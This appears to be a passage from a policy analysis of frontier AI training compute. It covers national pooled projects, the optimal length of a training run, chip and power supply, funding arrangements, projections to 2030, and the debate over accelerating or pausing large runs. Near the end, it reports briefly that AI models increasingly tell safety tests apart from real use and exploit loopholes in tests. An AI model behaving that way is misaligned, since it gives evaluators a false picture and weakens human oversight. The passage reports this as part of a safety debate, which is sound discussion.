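Some proposals would go much further and combine a country's AI computing in one project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the American Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI and cloud companies and give their orders the highest priority rating under defence law, which obliges American suppliers to fill them first.

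Supporters of a "CERN for AI" have a different model in mind, based on the physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 states fund together and whose results are public. The gigafactories, which von der Leyen compared to CERN in 2025, differ greatly from it because they are seven company-led sites that sell computing time rather than one shared laboratory. CERN's yearly budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs would pay for only a fraction of one gigafactory.

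In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an American project could complete a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, using 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. It assumed spending of roughly $240 billion a year, or about 0.8 per cent of national income, the share that went to the Apollo programme at its peak. That would buy the equivalent of 27 million H100s for a 100-day run, drawing about 7 gigawatts.

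The size of the training run depends on numerical precision. At 35 per cent utilisation, 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 8×10^28 FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit numbers and 1.6×10^29 with 8-bit numbers. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach about 2.4×10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's figure for the project is about eight times that, or some 16 months ahead of the trend.

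The other assumptions look harder to meet in late 2026. Twenty-seven million H100-equivalents is more than Nvidia will ship in all of 2026. They would need about 22 gigawatts at Blackwell's efficiency, so the power estimate assumes chips three times as efficient. No government has started a project on this scale, and only a year is left. The estimate is still a useful guide to what a country could do with about three years' notice.

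The five largest hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure for 2026 is more than three times the assumed yearly budget, so money is less of an obstacle than it first appears. A state would mainly add the power to combine chips now held by many companies in one training run. That would take computing capacity from other customers, including the AI developers whose revenue helps pay for the next chips. American priority rules do not bind TSMC or the Korean memory makers, although Nvidia could pass on its own share of their output.

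*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would notice such a project and might sabotage it to prevent one country from gaining lasting dominance. Estimates of the Horinger site from its rooftop cooling units support the claim that the project would be hard to hide. The counter-argument is that a government could protect a single project from theft more easily than several competing companies could protect theirs.

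A single project would also remove the rivals that now limit each company's power. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, tentatively concluded that combining Western projects would be a mistake, largely for this reason. Sharing control among many states would reduce the danger but slow decisions. The gigafactory deadline, for example, has already moved because member states needed more time to approve their budgets.

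### Whether most states should train frontier models

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that most states cannot train models at the leading developers' pace and should not try. The cost of frontier runs rises so quickly that a state that bought one suitable cluster would have to keep buying larger ones, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. They think countries can realistically control where models run, what data the models use and who may use them.

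Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, about 7 per cent of the memory in one GB300 rack. A rack costs roughly $5 million at Epoch AI's hardware price. Serving a country would take many racks, but a government could run its own copy for a sensitive task at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

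The case for training models domestically became stronger in June 2026, when the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning. Access returned on 1 July. Downloaded models offer some protection against such a loss, but they are less capable than the best closed ones. In a British and American government test, Kimi K3, a downloadable model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3's developer could also stop releasing new versions.

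Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using several protections at once, including negotiated guarantees of access, downloadable models and computing shared between neighbouring countries. They do not consider a national frontier model a realistic substitute for these.

A domestic cluster would not remove the dependence on foreign suppliers. Europe's gigafactories will use mainly American chips (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*), and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. Akimitsu argues that the danger of relying on a single supplier is losing the supply altogether, since even a large price rise for one component barely changes the cost of the final product. If exports stopped, the chips a country already had would keep working, which gives it more protection than access to a model over the internet. But the country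 could not buy the next generation, and within a few years its largest training run would fall far behind the frontier.

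## When to start a run and how long to let it last

Even with chips, power and money, a developer has to choose when to start and stop training. Starting earlier allows a longer run before a given release date, but by starting later the developer gets more computing power per dollar and can use training methods that get more out of each FLOP. Past a certain length, a run produces a worse model than a rival's run that started later and finished on the same day.

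*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, is an early analysis of when to start a long computation. It assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on a computer bought today should start at once. A longer one finishes sooner if the scientist waits and buys a faster machine. For a 41-month calculation, the best plan is to wait a year and then compute for 26 months, which saves about three months.

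### The longest useful run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, fixed the budget and the release date and asked how long an AI training run should last. The developer spends the whole budget on chips on the day the run starts. Suppose that the run lasts T years, and that chips per dollar and training methods together improve at a continuous rate of g a year. Starting T years before the release date means giving up T years of progress, which shrinks what the budget can achieve by a factor of e^(−gT). The chips then work for T years, so:

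effective size of the run ∝ T × e^(−gT)

Effective size counts better methods as if they were extra FLOP. It is largest where its derivative is zero:

e^(−gT) × (1 − gT) = 0, so T = 1/g

Epoch AI put newer figures into this formula in 2025. It estimated that methods improve threefold a year, so a model of given ability needs a third as much compute a year later, and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and 1/1.4 of a year is 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

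| Length of run | Effective size, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Runs of six and twelve months come out equal because, in the six months between their start dates, methods improve 1.73-fold and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.16-fold. Together these gains are a doubling, which makes up for the shorter run having half the time. Missing the best length by a few months makes little difference because the curve is flat near its peak, but a two-year run achieves less than half of what the budget could have.

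In the astronomers' version of the question, waiting to start brings the finish forward only if the run would take longer than the same 8.6 months. The example run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes 167 days on 100,000 H100s, so a developer who can afford that cluster gains nothing by waiting. A run of 3×10^27 FLOP on 100,000 Blackwell chips would take 13 months, and waiting three and a half months to start would bring the finish forward by less than a month.

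### When runs will reach the limit

Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models that were among the five largest at release. If that trend continues, run lengths will reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

OpenAI's runs do not clearly follow the trend. GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100s, according to leaked data that Transformer reported. GPT-6 Astra trained for 90 to 120 days on a cluster with about 30 times the computing power, according to press reports. If later runs lengthened 1.4-fold a year from there, they would reach 8.6 months in 2029. But *GPT 6*, a commentator's page of rough estimates, puts the start of training around January 2026 and the end of pre-training around July, before the release on 3 September. That would be about eight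 months from the start of training to release, almost at the limit. Neither figure comes from OpenAI, and the longer one may include weeks when most of the cluster was doing other work.

It is also doubtful that developers choose run lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post based on work done in 2023, compared the theory with 95 past runs. The runs used GPUs that were two and a half years old on average. Longer runs got more FLOP per dollar, so developers could have gained by training longer. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said new chips and methods were too hard to predict to plan around.

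The post still described a limit of this kind as plausible, because the longest run in the data lasted six months. Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but it still expected a ceiling of about a year to hold. The formula is best read as that ceiling, not as a forecast for any particular run.

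### How fast methods improve

Better methods account for nearly 80 per cent of the combined rate, so the best run length depends mostly on them. Replacing the 1.35-fold hardware figure with Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49-fold shortens the best run only to 8.0 months. Estimates for methods vary far more than those for hardware.

At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that core training algorithms have improved by only about 30 per cent a year since 2018, though its author has never trained a language model. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used records from a public contest in which entrants train a small model as fast as possible. At the high end, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that also covers reinforcement learning and other late-stage training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress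 Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing ability has fallen.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithms | 1.3× | 21 months |
| Gundlach, same data and model size | 1.6× | 16 months |
| Gundlach, with better data | 2.2× | 11 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 3× | 8.6 months |
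| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) | 4.6 months (12 to 3) |
| MIRI, catching up | 16× to 60× | 4 to 3 months |

The lengths apply the formula to each rate, with hardware improving 1.35-fold.

The rate of algorithmic progress that matters for timing a run is the rate a developer gains purely by waiting, which is probably lower than most of these estimates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small-scale experiments, those innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest appears only as runs get bigger. The transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in one of 3×10^16. A developer that already uses transformers gets that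 added gain by enlarging its run, without having to wait.

MIRI's rates are also a poor guide, because a company that is catching up can train on the output of a stronger model, which the leading developer cannot do. A best run length of around a year is therefore at least as plausible as 8.6 months for pre-training at the frontier.

### Growing budgets and chips added during a run

The basic formula assumes a fixed budget, but OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If a developer has to buy all its chips at the start, a growing budget is another reason to wait, and the best run gets much shorter. If it can add chips as money comes in, it can start earlier and still spend the later money on the run.

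Sevilla and colleagues added a formula for this second case in May 2026. It assumes that the training method stays the same from start to finish. With their older growth rates, the best length was 10.2 months. With methods improving threefold and hardware 1.35-fold, the results are:

| Budget | Chips all bought at the start | Chips added during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8.6 months | Not applicable |
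| Tripling every year | 4.8 months | 6.6 months |
| Quadrupling every year | 4.3 months | 6.2 months |

Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its 8.6-month figure because it thought developers could add chips mid-run. Under the newer formula, adding chips mid-run appears to remove only part of the effect of growing budgets. When most of the chips arrive late, an outdated method wastes more compute, so starting later with a better method still helps.

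Google's experiments with groups of chips joining a run showed that adding chips has become easier, but replacing old chips with a new generation is harder. A commenter on the forum version of *The longest training run* pointed out that new chips have different memory, number formats and network speeds, so a model designed for the old ones may use them inefficiently. People associated with EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware midway.

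### Chip prices and rents

Rising prices reduce the gain from waiting. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that Nvidia has told large customers to expect increases of more than 15 per cent on servers shipping in early 2027. If higher prices cancelled out all hardware progress, only methods would improve with time, and the best run length would be 10.9 months. The same figure applies to a company that has already bought its cluster, because waiting does not make those chips faster.

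Hardware also improves in jumps. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every one to two years, so delaying a run by a few months usually doesn't bring a better chip. As of December 2026, the next generation is Rubin, which few developers can get in large numbers.

A renter, by contrast, pays for chips multiplied by hours, so the same money buys a long run on a few chips or a short run on many. The length of the run therefore does not matter, and the renter should train when a dollar buys the most effective compute. One-year H100 rents rose about 60 per cent in the year to October 2026. If methods improved threefold over that year, a dollar bought almost twice as much effective compute at the end of it, so waiting was still worthwhile. If they improved only 1.6-fold, Gundlach's lower figure, a dollar bought about as much as before.

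In a shortage, a renter can seldom wait and then get a huge cluster for a few weeks. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. It also asked providers for 64 older GPUs, and half had none left. A renter that finds a large enough cluster should probably take it right away.

Sevilla and colleagues counted the full price of the chips as a cost of one run, but the chips are still worth a lot when the run ends. In a chip shortage, an owner's main cost is the rent it could have earned by leasing them out. That cost grows with every month of training, which favours a shorter run on more chips.

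### Competitors' releases

Competition shortens runs too. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 8 flagship models released by seven leading developers from March to December 2023, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. At the 2026 pace, these developers would release about 33 during an 8.6-month run. The counts depend on the definition of a flagship, but a developer that trains for most of a year clearly leaves its customers with an old model for a long time.

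A developer can release sooner without losing much effective size. A four-month run reaches about 80 per cent of the best effective size, and a three-month run reaches two-thirds while using its chips for about a third as long. This probably explains why reported runs are so much shorter than the limit. Sevilla and colleagues add that uncertainty also favours shorter runs, because a developer that cannot predict next year's chips or budget has reason not to commit its money to one long project.

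### Training one base model repeatedly

The formula assumes that a single run produces the model, using methods fixed on the first day. But a developer can pre-train one base model and then improve it with several rounds of reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came only from later training. Longpre, a researcher quoted by Fast Company Middle East, says companies release new variants every week or two in this way.

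This weakens the case for delaying pre-training, since a developer can add new reinforcement-learning methods afterward. Each round of training can also be short, so customers get updates more often even when total training on one base model runs well past 8.6 months.

A base model still goes out of date. OpenAI's engineers kept changing the design and settings of their system for the video game Dota 2 while they trained it. When they trained a new version from scratch with everything they had learned, it beat the old one in 98 per cent of games after only 20 per cent as much training. The saving would be smaller for a language model whose design had changed little, but at some point a new pre-training run becomes cheaper than more work on the old base.

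### Growth after run length stops rising

Lengthening a run from 100 days to 8.6 months would give it 2.6 times as much compute on the same chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that increase equals about seven months of growth, and a developer can gain it only once. A run of 3×10^27 FLOP would need about 150,000 Blackwell chips over 8.6 months, compared with 400,000 over 100 days.

After that, apart from gains in utilisation, bigger runs need more chips or faster ones. For run sizes to keep growing fivefold a year, the computing power of the largest training cluster would have to grow just as fast. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. The largest run's share of new chips would therefore have to double every year. OpenAI's next cluster of 400,000 Blackwells would equal about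 4 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output. If the share doubled every year from there, it would pass half in less than four years.

If the largest run instead kept a constant share of new chips, its size would grow only 2.5-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take about two and a half years, compared with 17 months at the fivefold rate.

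## Which funding arrangements bring a larger run soonest

Money brings a larger run forward only if it shortens the slowest step in preparing for it. A developer can order chips while builders finish the site, so those two waits overlap. Installation has to wait for both, and training has to wait for installation:

time to a finished run = the longer of chip delivery and site readiness + installation + training

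Lead times grow with the size of the project. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that a developer could rent up to $30 million of chips almost at once, but would wait about half a year to buy up to $1 billion's worth. A $3 billion project needed a new data centre, which took one to two years. A project of $10 billion to $30 billion needed a very large data centre or a power plant, which took two to three years. Upgrading a chip factory took about two years, and building a new one took four to five.

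The table applies the formula to five invented cases, with all times in months:

| Starting position | Chips | Site | Installation | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty land | 9 | 24 | 2 | 6 | 32 |
| Empty land, chips six months sooner | 3 | 24 | 2 | 6 | 32 |
| Empty land, site a year sooner | 9 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Finished site with power but no chips | 9 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| Working cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

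If the site starts as empty land, paying extra for early chips doesn't bring the run forward, because the chips sit in storage until the site is finished. Finishing the site a year sooner brings the run forward by a year, but finishing it 18 months sooner brings it forward by only 15 months, because the run then has to wait for the chips.

### A run of 5×10^27 FLOP in six months

Suppose that a developer wants to do 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of Grok 4's run, in six months. At 35 per cent utilisation, one H100 does about 5.5×10^21 FLOP in that time, so the developer needs:

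5×10^27 ÷ 5.5×10^21 ≈ 0.9 million H100-equivalents

Colossus 1 has about 0.3 million. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million, so the run would have taken more than half of it. The developer would need about 360,000 Blackwell GPUs, which draw roughly 815 megawatts before cooling. A new data centre for them would cost about $29 billion, and running them for six months would cost about $3.2 billion at the owner's rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Using 8-bit numbers throughout would halve the number of chips needed.

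A few sites had grown large enough by late 2026. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, Meta's Prometheus 1.0 million in October and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, 1.0 million in November. Abilene's 824 megawatts would power Blackwell chips equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s, just enough for the run.

The owners of these sites can therefore start the run without waiting for chips or buildings, but they need to take a very large number of chips away from experiments and customers for half a year. An owner that started in December 2026 could finish in June 2027.

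### How the arrangements compare

The run sizes in this table assume six months of training at 35 per cent utilisation.

| Arrangement | Constraint it lifts | Earliest effect | Largest run | Who bears the risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting chips from other uses | Competing claims inside the company | Weeks | 5×10^27 at Abilene | The developer, which loses sales or experiments | Good estimates of chip numbers |
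| Renting a working cluster | Chips, site and installation | About a month | 1.6×10^27 on Colossus 1 | The tenant, and the owner if the tenant leaves | Anthropic's deal with SpaceX |
| Long lease | Purchase money, often the site too | 9 to 20 months | About 6×10^27 per gigawatt | The developer, lenders and any guarantor | Anthropic's TPU and building leases |
| Prepaying for memory or wafers | Place in the chip queue | 5 months, or 2 to 3 years if it needs a new factory | No fixed limit | The buyer | Nvidia's supply commitments |
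| Chip maker's guarantee | Lenders' doubts about the developer | 2028 | About 3×10^28 at the Ohio site | The chip maker, up to a limit | Signed contracts, no finished building |
| Public procurement | Lack of private money | 1 to 3 years | 5×10^26 at a full-size EU gigafactory | Taxpayers | Lux and JUPITER |
| Pooled national project | Division of chips among companies | Unknown | 3×10^28 on the chips five developers had in 2025 | Taxpayers and displaced customers | Estimates only |

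Shifting chips to the run is the fastest arrangement, and the run takes a smaller share of a large developer's fleet each year. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, to roughly 7 million H100-equivalents. The run would need 13 per cent of that. GPT-6 Astra reportedly used about 14 per cent of the end-2025 fleet, so OpenAI has probably committed a similar share before.

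Anthropic earns almost $7 of revenue per dollar of serving compute, so taking $3.2 billion of chip time from customers would give up more than $20 billion of sales. Taking it from researchers would lose no sales, but it would delay the experiments that improve later models.

Renting an existing cluster is also quick. When Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 in May 2026, it expected to have more than 220,000 GPUs within the month, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). It announced higher usage limits for paying customers at the same time, so the first benefit was probably better service rather than a larger run. On Colossus 1 alone, the 5×10^27 run would take about 18 months.

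The cluster may also be better suited to serving customers' requests than to one huge training run. SpaceX had trouble combining it with its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A tenant that wanted to train across it and other sites could have the same trouble.

A compute rental can end before a training run does. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX have grown since May and now allow up to $120.5 billion of spending through 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. But the non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk called the original deal a 180-day lease and said SpaceX wanted to be able to take the capacity back, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With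 Chilling AI Warning*. A six-month run that began in December 2026 could in principle lose some of its chips in April.

A long lease is slower but allows a larger run. Anthropic announced its $50 billion plan in November 2025, and the first leased TPU racks were arriving nine months later, by August 2026. Epoch AI expects lenders to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for the racks by summer 2027, so most of the chips should arrive within about 20 months of the announcement. Anthropic avoided the wait in the "empty land" row above by using five sites whose developers already had land and power. The largest site has only 430 megawatts, so a run of 5×10^27 FLOP would have to span at least two of them.

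Guarantees and prepayments help with later training runs. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio site should lead to a far larger cluster than any lease signed so far, but the first building will not be ready until 2028. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028 the way Anthropic's racks were financed. A prepayment can bring chips within about five months if the supplier has spare output, but in late 2026 suppliers had almost none.

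Public procurement does poorly on both speed and size. Lux took 13 months from announcement to opening and has about 1 per cent of the computing power that the 5×10^27 FLOP run needs. The centre planned at Argonne could do about 1.4×10^27 FLOP in six months, but it has no opening date. Britain, Germany and Japan were once among the leading supercomputing powers, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that they now play marginal roles in AI machines. Their researchers can rent chips in other countries, so the decline affects them less, but their governments have little to offer a developer of frontier models.

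The timing of a pooled project is the hardest to estimate. A government with the legal power to take over existing chips could skip the waits for delivery and construction. It would still have to connect sites that belong to rival companies, and nobody has trained a frontier model that way. Epoch AI thinks a national effort could also shorten construction by spending heavily at the start, but says there is little evidence on how much time extra spending can save.

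A developer that already has a large fleet can get to a 5×10^27 FLOP run soonest by shifting its own chips. A developer with a small fleet should look for a working cluster first and sign a lease for the run after that.

### Whether finance adds chips or only moves them

Most of the quick arrangements transfer chips from one user to another. SpaceX lost the compute that Anthropic gained from Colossus 1, and a developer that outbids others for chips leaves them with fewer. This suggests that new money generally moves chips between buyers first and adds to the total only after new factories open.

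The evidence from chip makers mostly supports it. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues concluded that TSMC could not build enough capacity to meet demand for two years, so one customer could get more wafers only if another gave some up. Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026) reported that TSMC's C.C. Wei said in June that demand had "outstripped what we can supply". In early December, Wei joked to customers at a ceremony in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, followed him on stage and asked for more, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*.

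Output has not followed spending in the short term either. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers more than tripled between April and October 2026. Over the same period, Epoch AI found no acceleration in the computing capacity that chip makers sell each quarter. That capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because much of Nvidia's money pays for parts due in 2027 and 2028.

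AI companies can get more working AI chips before any new factory opens by outbidding phone makers for wafers. The world's wafer supply stays the same, but more of it goes to accelerators, provided that somebody also pays memory makers enough to supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Funding can also get finished chips running sooner, and the potential gain is much larger. By Epoch AI's estimates, cutting installation time from six months to three would have added about 4 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is enough for four simultaneous runs of 5×10^27 FLOP, without extra wafers. Paying for on-site power, cooling equipment and electricians directly shortens installation. A developer with the site problem Amazon's staff described would gain more from buying a gas turbine than from ordering more chips.

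The new factories will start to add significant capacity in the second half of 2027. JPMorgan expects TSMC to add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual yearly expansion, according to *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. The Arizona plant where Wei spoke was only breaking ground. If it takes the usual three to five years to build, it will open between late 2029 and late 2031. Money committed in December 2026 can therefore determine who gets chips in 2027, but it will have little effect on how many chips there are before 2029.

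### How far training could grow by 2030

Bengio, Clare and colleagues project in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. They also estimate that if compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest models of 2030 would use about 3,000 times as much as those of early 2026. Starting from Grok 4, these multiples give about 6×10^28 and 1.5×10^30 FLOP.

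These projections take their estimate of chip supply from Epoch AI's 2024 study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. It found that chip makers could supply enough accelerators for a run of 9×10^29 FLOP by 2030, even with the supply split among several developers and some chips reserved for serving customers. The estimates ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run, or 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP. The low end equals the combined computing power of all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025.

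Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, compared with about one gigawatt at the largest site in November 2026. They think the chip and power industries can support this growth "if investment is sustained". One of their main uncertainties is whether it will be, since the next generation of runs may cost $1 billion to $10 billion each and many businesses are struggling to make use of AI. One McKinsey estimate, cited by The Information, puts demand for data centres at 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost approaching $7 trillion.

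Growth rates from 2026 give a check on these figures. The table starts from a largest run of 10^27 FLOP in late 2026, near the middle of the likely range, and extends it by four years:

| What happens from 2026 to 2030 | Growth per year | Largest run at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2020 continues | 5× | 6×10^29 FLOP |
| The largest run keeps a constant share of new chips | 2.5× | 4×10^28 FLOP |
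| The largest run keeps the same budget | 1.49× | 5×10^27 FLOP |

The 3,000-fold figure requires the largest developer to take an ever larger share of the world's chips, but the 125-fold projection does not, because it is close to the middle row. With a fixed budget, the run that a few companies could do in 2027 by shifting chips would have to wait until 2030.

Critics expect something nearer the middle row or below it. Epoch AI argued in its study of lead times that investors will not commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once when they don't know what a larger model will earn, so they will enlarge clusters in steps and wait to see the returns from each one. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, though it could add as little as four months. At the time, OpenAI's computing stock was growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would have produced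 a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. Epoch AI expected training runs to avoid the slowdown for a year or two because developers could give them a larger share of their chips.

So far the opposite has happened. OpenAI's compute spending roughly tripled in 2026, growing faster than before, while the largest known runs fell behind the fivefold trend. Developers seem to have used the extra chips to serve customers and run experiments. The argument about lead times may still prove right, because it applies most strongly to projects above $30 billion, and few of those are complete.

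Construction plans suggest a moderate slowdown in the growth of the largest computing sites. The record for computing power at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, up from the 1.1 million it projected for Colossus 2 in July 2026. That would be a doubling about every ten months. Hyperion could do 2×10^28 FLOP in six months if Meta used the whole site for one training run.

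Training text may run short before chips do. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, cites evidence that the best amount of training text has risen well above the standard 20 tokens per parameter, and suggests that 240 could be best for a model that uses only a small part of its parameters at a time. On that basis, a run of 4×10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and the run of 5×10^27 FLOP would need about 450 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held roughly 240 trillion tokens before 2023.

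None of the funding arrangements adds to the stock of human writing, but developers can work around this. A model can read the same text about five times with little loss, so the run would need only about 90 trillion different tokens. Developers can also add images and video, or spend more of the run on reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training material. Bengio and colleagues note that this works well where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In creative writing or strategic planning, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next.

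Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or speeds up by 2030. They treat all four as plausible. A fall in investment is one possible cause of a stall.

### Whether to speed up the largest runs

The arrangements above would let a few companies train much larger models in 2027, and people disagree about whether they should.

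Those who want to go faster often point to competition with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must build the largest clusters at home and keep its lead, because the country with the most advanced AI would gain a decisive military advantage. Others stress AI's benefits. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Developers also have a commercial reason to go faster, since they need better models to earn the revenue they assumed when they signed their compute contracts.

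Competition with China is a weaker reason to speed up a single run than to speed up the whole industry. China's supply of chips is so much smaller that delaying one American run by six months would not close the gap. Advocates of speed can answer that Chinese companies catch up quickly by learning from stronger models, so a lead in chips does not guarantee a lead in AI.

It is also unclear how much a larger run would deliver. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, although the model had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted. These laws predict technical scores, and customers may not pay in proportion to those scores.

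A different group would rather spend the same computing on many smaller runs. CSET made an early version of this case before ChatGPT's release, arguing that growth in compute would slow and that researchers should turn to more efficient methods and specific applications. Its example was AlphaFold, which made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology without record amounts of compute. Growth did not slow as CSET expected, but the trade-off remains. The 5×10^27 run takes 4 billion H100-hours, enough for ten runs the size of Grok 4's, about 740 the size of the larger Apertus model's, or 4,000 academic awards of a million hours each.

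AI companies already act partly on this view. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-5 a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5. The main objection is that some methods, such as the transformer, show their full value only in large runs, so a laboratory that did only small runs could underestimate them. This matters less for universities and governments, because they cannot afford the largest runs.

The main argument for going slower is safety. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed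 safely and the public supports doing so.

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no policy recommendations but describes the problem that worries supporters of a pause. Models improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. Safety testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If each generation arrives sooner, testers have less time to learn from the last one.

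Some recent evidence supports that concern. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times faster on benchmark tasks since October 2025, though the estimate is very uncertain. METR found no evidence that AI, working on its own, was making highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Such contributions would be a stronger reason to stop.

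Critics of a pause reply that developers would not keep to it. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for one and founded xAI the same year. A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in model size afterwards. If the largest runs stayed the same size for a year while chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold, a developer could then train a model 2.5 times as large with the same share of new chips. Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work.

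A limit on the size of runs might also miss much of the progress. Bengio and colleagues use an estimate that methods improve by two to six times a year, so a developer held to 5×10^27 FLOP could get the results of a run two to six times that size a year later. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that AI systems that improve AI methods could speed up progress with no new hardware. Epoch AI's view suggests otherwise, since developers need compute for the experiments that uncover better methods. If Epoch AI is right, slowing the growth of total compute would slow progress much more than limiting final runs would.

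Supporters of slower progress have options other than a cap. Democrats in the US Congress plan to pursue laws on independent testing and company liability when the new session opens in January 2027. Such laws could delay a model's release without limiting the compute used to train it.

Governments could detect some breaches of a cap from the outside. A run of 5×10^27 FLOP needs about 815 megawatts of computing equipment, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. But an image cannot show whether a site is training one model or answering millions of users. If a company shifted its own chips into a large run, nothing visible would change, so a government would have to get the information from the developer or its cloud supplier.
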